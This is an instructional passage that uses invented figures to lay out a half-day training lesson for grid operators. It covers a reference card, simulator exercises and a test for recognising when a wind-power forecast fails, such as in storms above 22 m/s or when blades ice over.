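The following half-day lesson is an illustration with invented figures. A grid company has 3,000 MW of wind farms and buys a forecast of their output six hours ahead. It holds 300 MW of reserve against forecast errors. As in the earlier example, the forecast is wrong in strong winds: it is about 500 MW too high when the predicted wind at the western farms is above 22 m/s. Three years of records contain nine such storms. The instructor uses five of them to write the lesson and saves the other four for the test.

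**Past days.** Trainees work through 20 past days, 15 good and five bad. The first few are all good, to avoid a bad first impression. For each one, trainees see the weather and write down their own estimate of wind output. Then they see the forecast, write down the output they would plan for, and learn what happened. Six of the days look like this:

| Day | Predicted wind at western farms (m/s) | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Forecast minus actual (MW) |
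|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,050 | 1,010 | +40 |
| 2 | 5 | 240 | 290 | −50 |
| 3 | 14 | 2,480 | 2,400 | +80 |
| 4 | 21 | 2,790 | 2,700 | +90 |
| 5 | 23 | 2,810 | 2,290 | +520 |
| 6 | 25 | 2,820 | 2,330 | +490 |

Trainees then sort the 20 days into good and bad, as in PNNL's exercise, and note what the bad ones have in common. Every wind forecast has some error, so the instructor defines a bad day as one when the forecast misses by more than the 300 MW reserve. The forecasts for days 4 and 5 differ by only 20 MW, but the actual output differs by 410 MW. After the sorting, the instructor explains why turbines shut down, states the 22 m/s rule, and tells the class that it applies to only about one hour in 220.

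**The card.** Each trainee gets one page to keep at the desk:

| Sign | What the forecast tends to do | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted wind above 22 m/s at the western farms | About 500 MW too high | Estimate output from farms the storm has reached; keep 500 MW extra ready |
| Predicted wind above 29 m/s anywhere | Unknown, because the training data has no such hour | Keep extra generation ready; call the forecasting desk |
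| A farm's wind reading unchanged for an hour | Follows the old reading | Call the farm; use the second vendor's forecast |
| Three half-hourly misses in the same direction, each larger than the last, the latest above 200 MW | Cause unknown | Call a farm and ask what its turbines are doing |
| Steady light wind at night | Within about 60 MW | Use it without adjustment |

The last row is meant to discourage needless overriding. The bottom of the page gives the forecast's version, the dates of its training data, and the date of the next refit, when the card expires. If the vendor has not disclosed the highest wind speed in the training data, the second row should list it as unknown.

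The 200 MW condition in the fourth row keeps the row from triggering too often. If half-hourly errors are independent and equally likely to fall either way, three consecutive errors will share a direction a quarter of the time and be in rising order of size one time in six. Without the condition, the row would therefore trigger in one half-hour out of 24, or twice a day. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the condition cuts that to about once every four days. Real errors are correlated, so the row would trigger more often than that, but a phone call takes little time.

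Each trainee runs three afternoons in the simulator, only one of which contains a failure. The instructor doesn't tell trainees how many do. The phone rings often and other alarms come in, to match the high workload in the FAA's rerouting experiment.

In the third afternoon, freezing drizzle coats the turbine blades with ice. The predicted wind is a moderate 11 m/s, the measured wind agrees, and the card doesn't mention ice. The forecast stays at 1,800 MW:

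| Time | Actual output (MW) | Forecast minus actual (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 1,810 | −10 |
| 14:30 | 1,740 | +60 |
| 15:00 | 1,670 | +130 |
| 15:30 | 1,590 | +210 |
| 16:00 | 1,510 | +290 |
| 16:30 | 1,420 | +380 |

Demand will peak at 19:00, and the last available slow unit needs three hours to start, so the trainee has to order it by 16:00. A trainee who waits for the forecast error to exceed the 300 MW reserve will act at 16:30, half an hour too late. The card's fourth row applies at 15:30, which leaves the trainee half an hour to call a farm, learn about the ice and order the unit.

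A trainee may instead check the first row, see that 11 m/s is far below 22, and conclude that the forecast is safe today. Teaching a list of failures risks this mistake, and the simulator can reveal it without affecting the real grid. The instructor records which displays the trainee opens and when they first remark on the misses, call a farm and order the unit. In the two ordinary afternoons, the instructor also records how much unneeded generation the trainee orders.

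Trainees finish with a test on 24 past hours they haven't seen. Four are storm hours, one from each storm the instructor saved. Twelve have predicted winds between 18 and 22 m/s, where trainees are most likely to apply the storm rule by mistake, and eight are ordinary hours, including some calm nights. For each hour, trainees decide whether to use the forecast, plan for less wind, or keep extra generation ready. They have the card in front of them, as they would at work.

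The instructor keeps two scores, one for how often the trainee acted on the rule in storm hours and one for how often the trainee rightly left the forecast alone in the other 20 hours. A combined score would hide a trainee who doubts every forecast. Neither score is much use for judging one person. Someone who tosses a coin will catch all four storms one time in 16, and someone who wrongly overrides the forecast in one ordinary hour out of seven still has about a 5 percent chance of a clean record over 20. A class of 12 makes 48 decisions about storms, enough to show whether the lesson as a whole worked. But those decisions come from only four storms, so they are better evidence of whether the trainees understood the rule than of whether the rule is sound.

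To find out whether the half-day is worth the operators' time, the company could give a second crew only the card and a ten-minute briefing, then set both crews the same test. If the scores are equal, the card and briefing are enough. The company should repeat the test three months later with different hours to see whether the trainees remember to use the rule.
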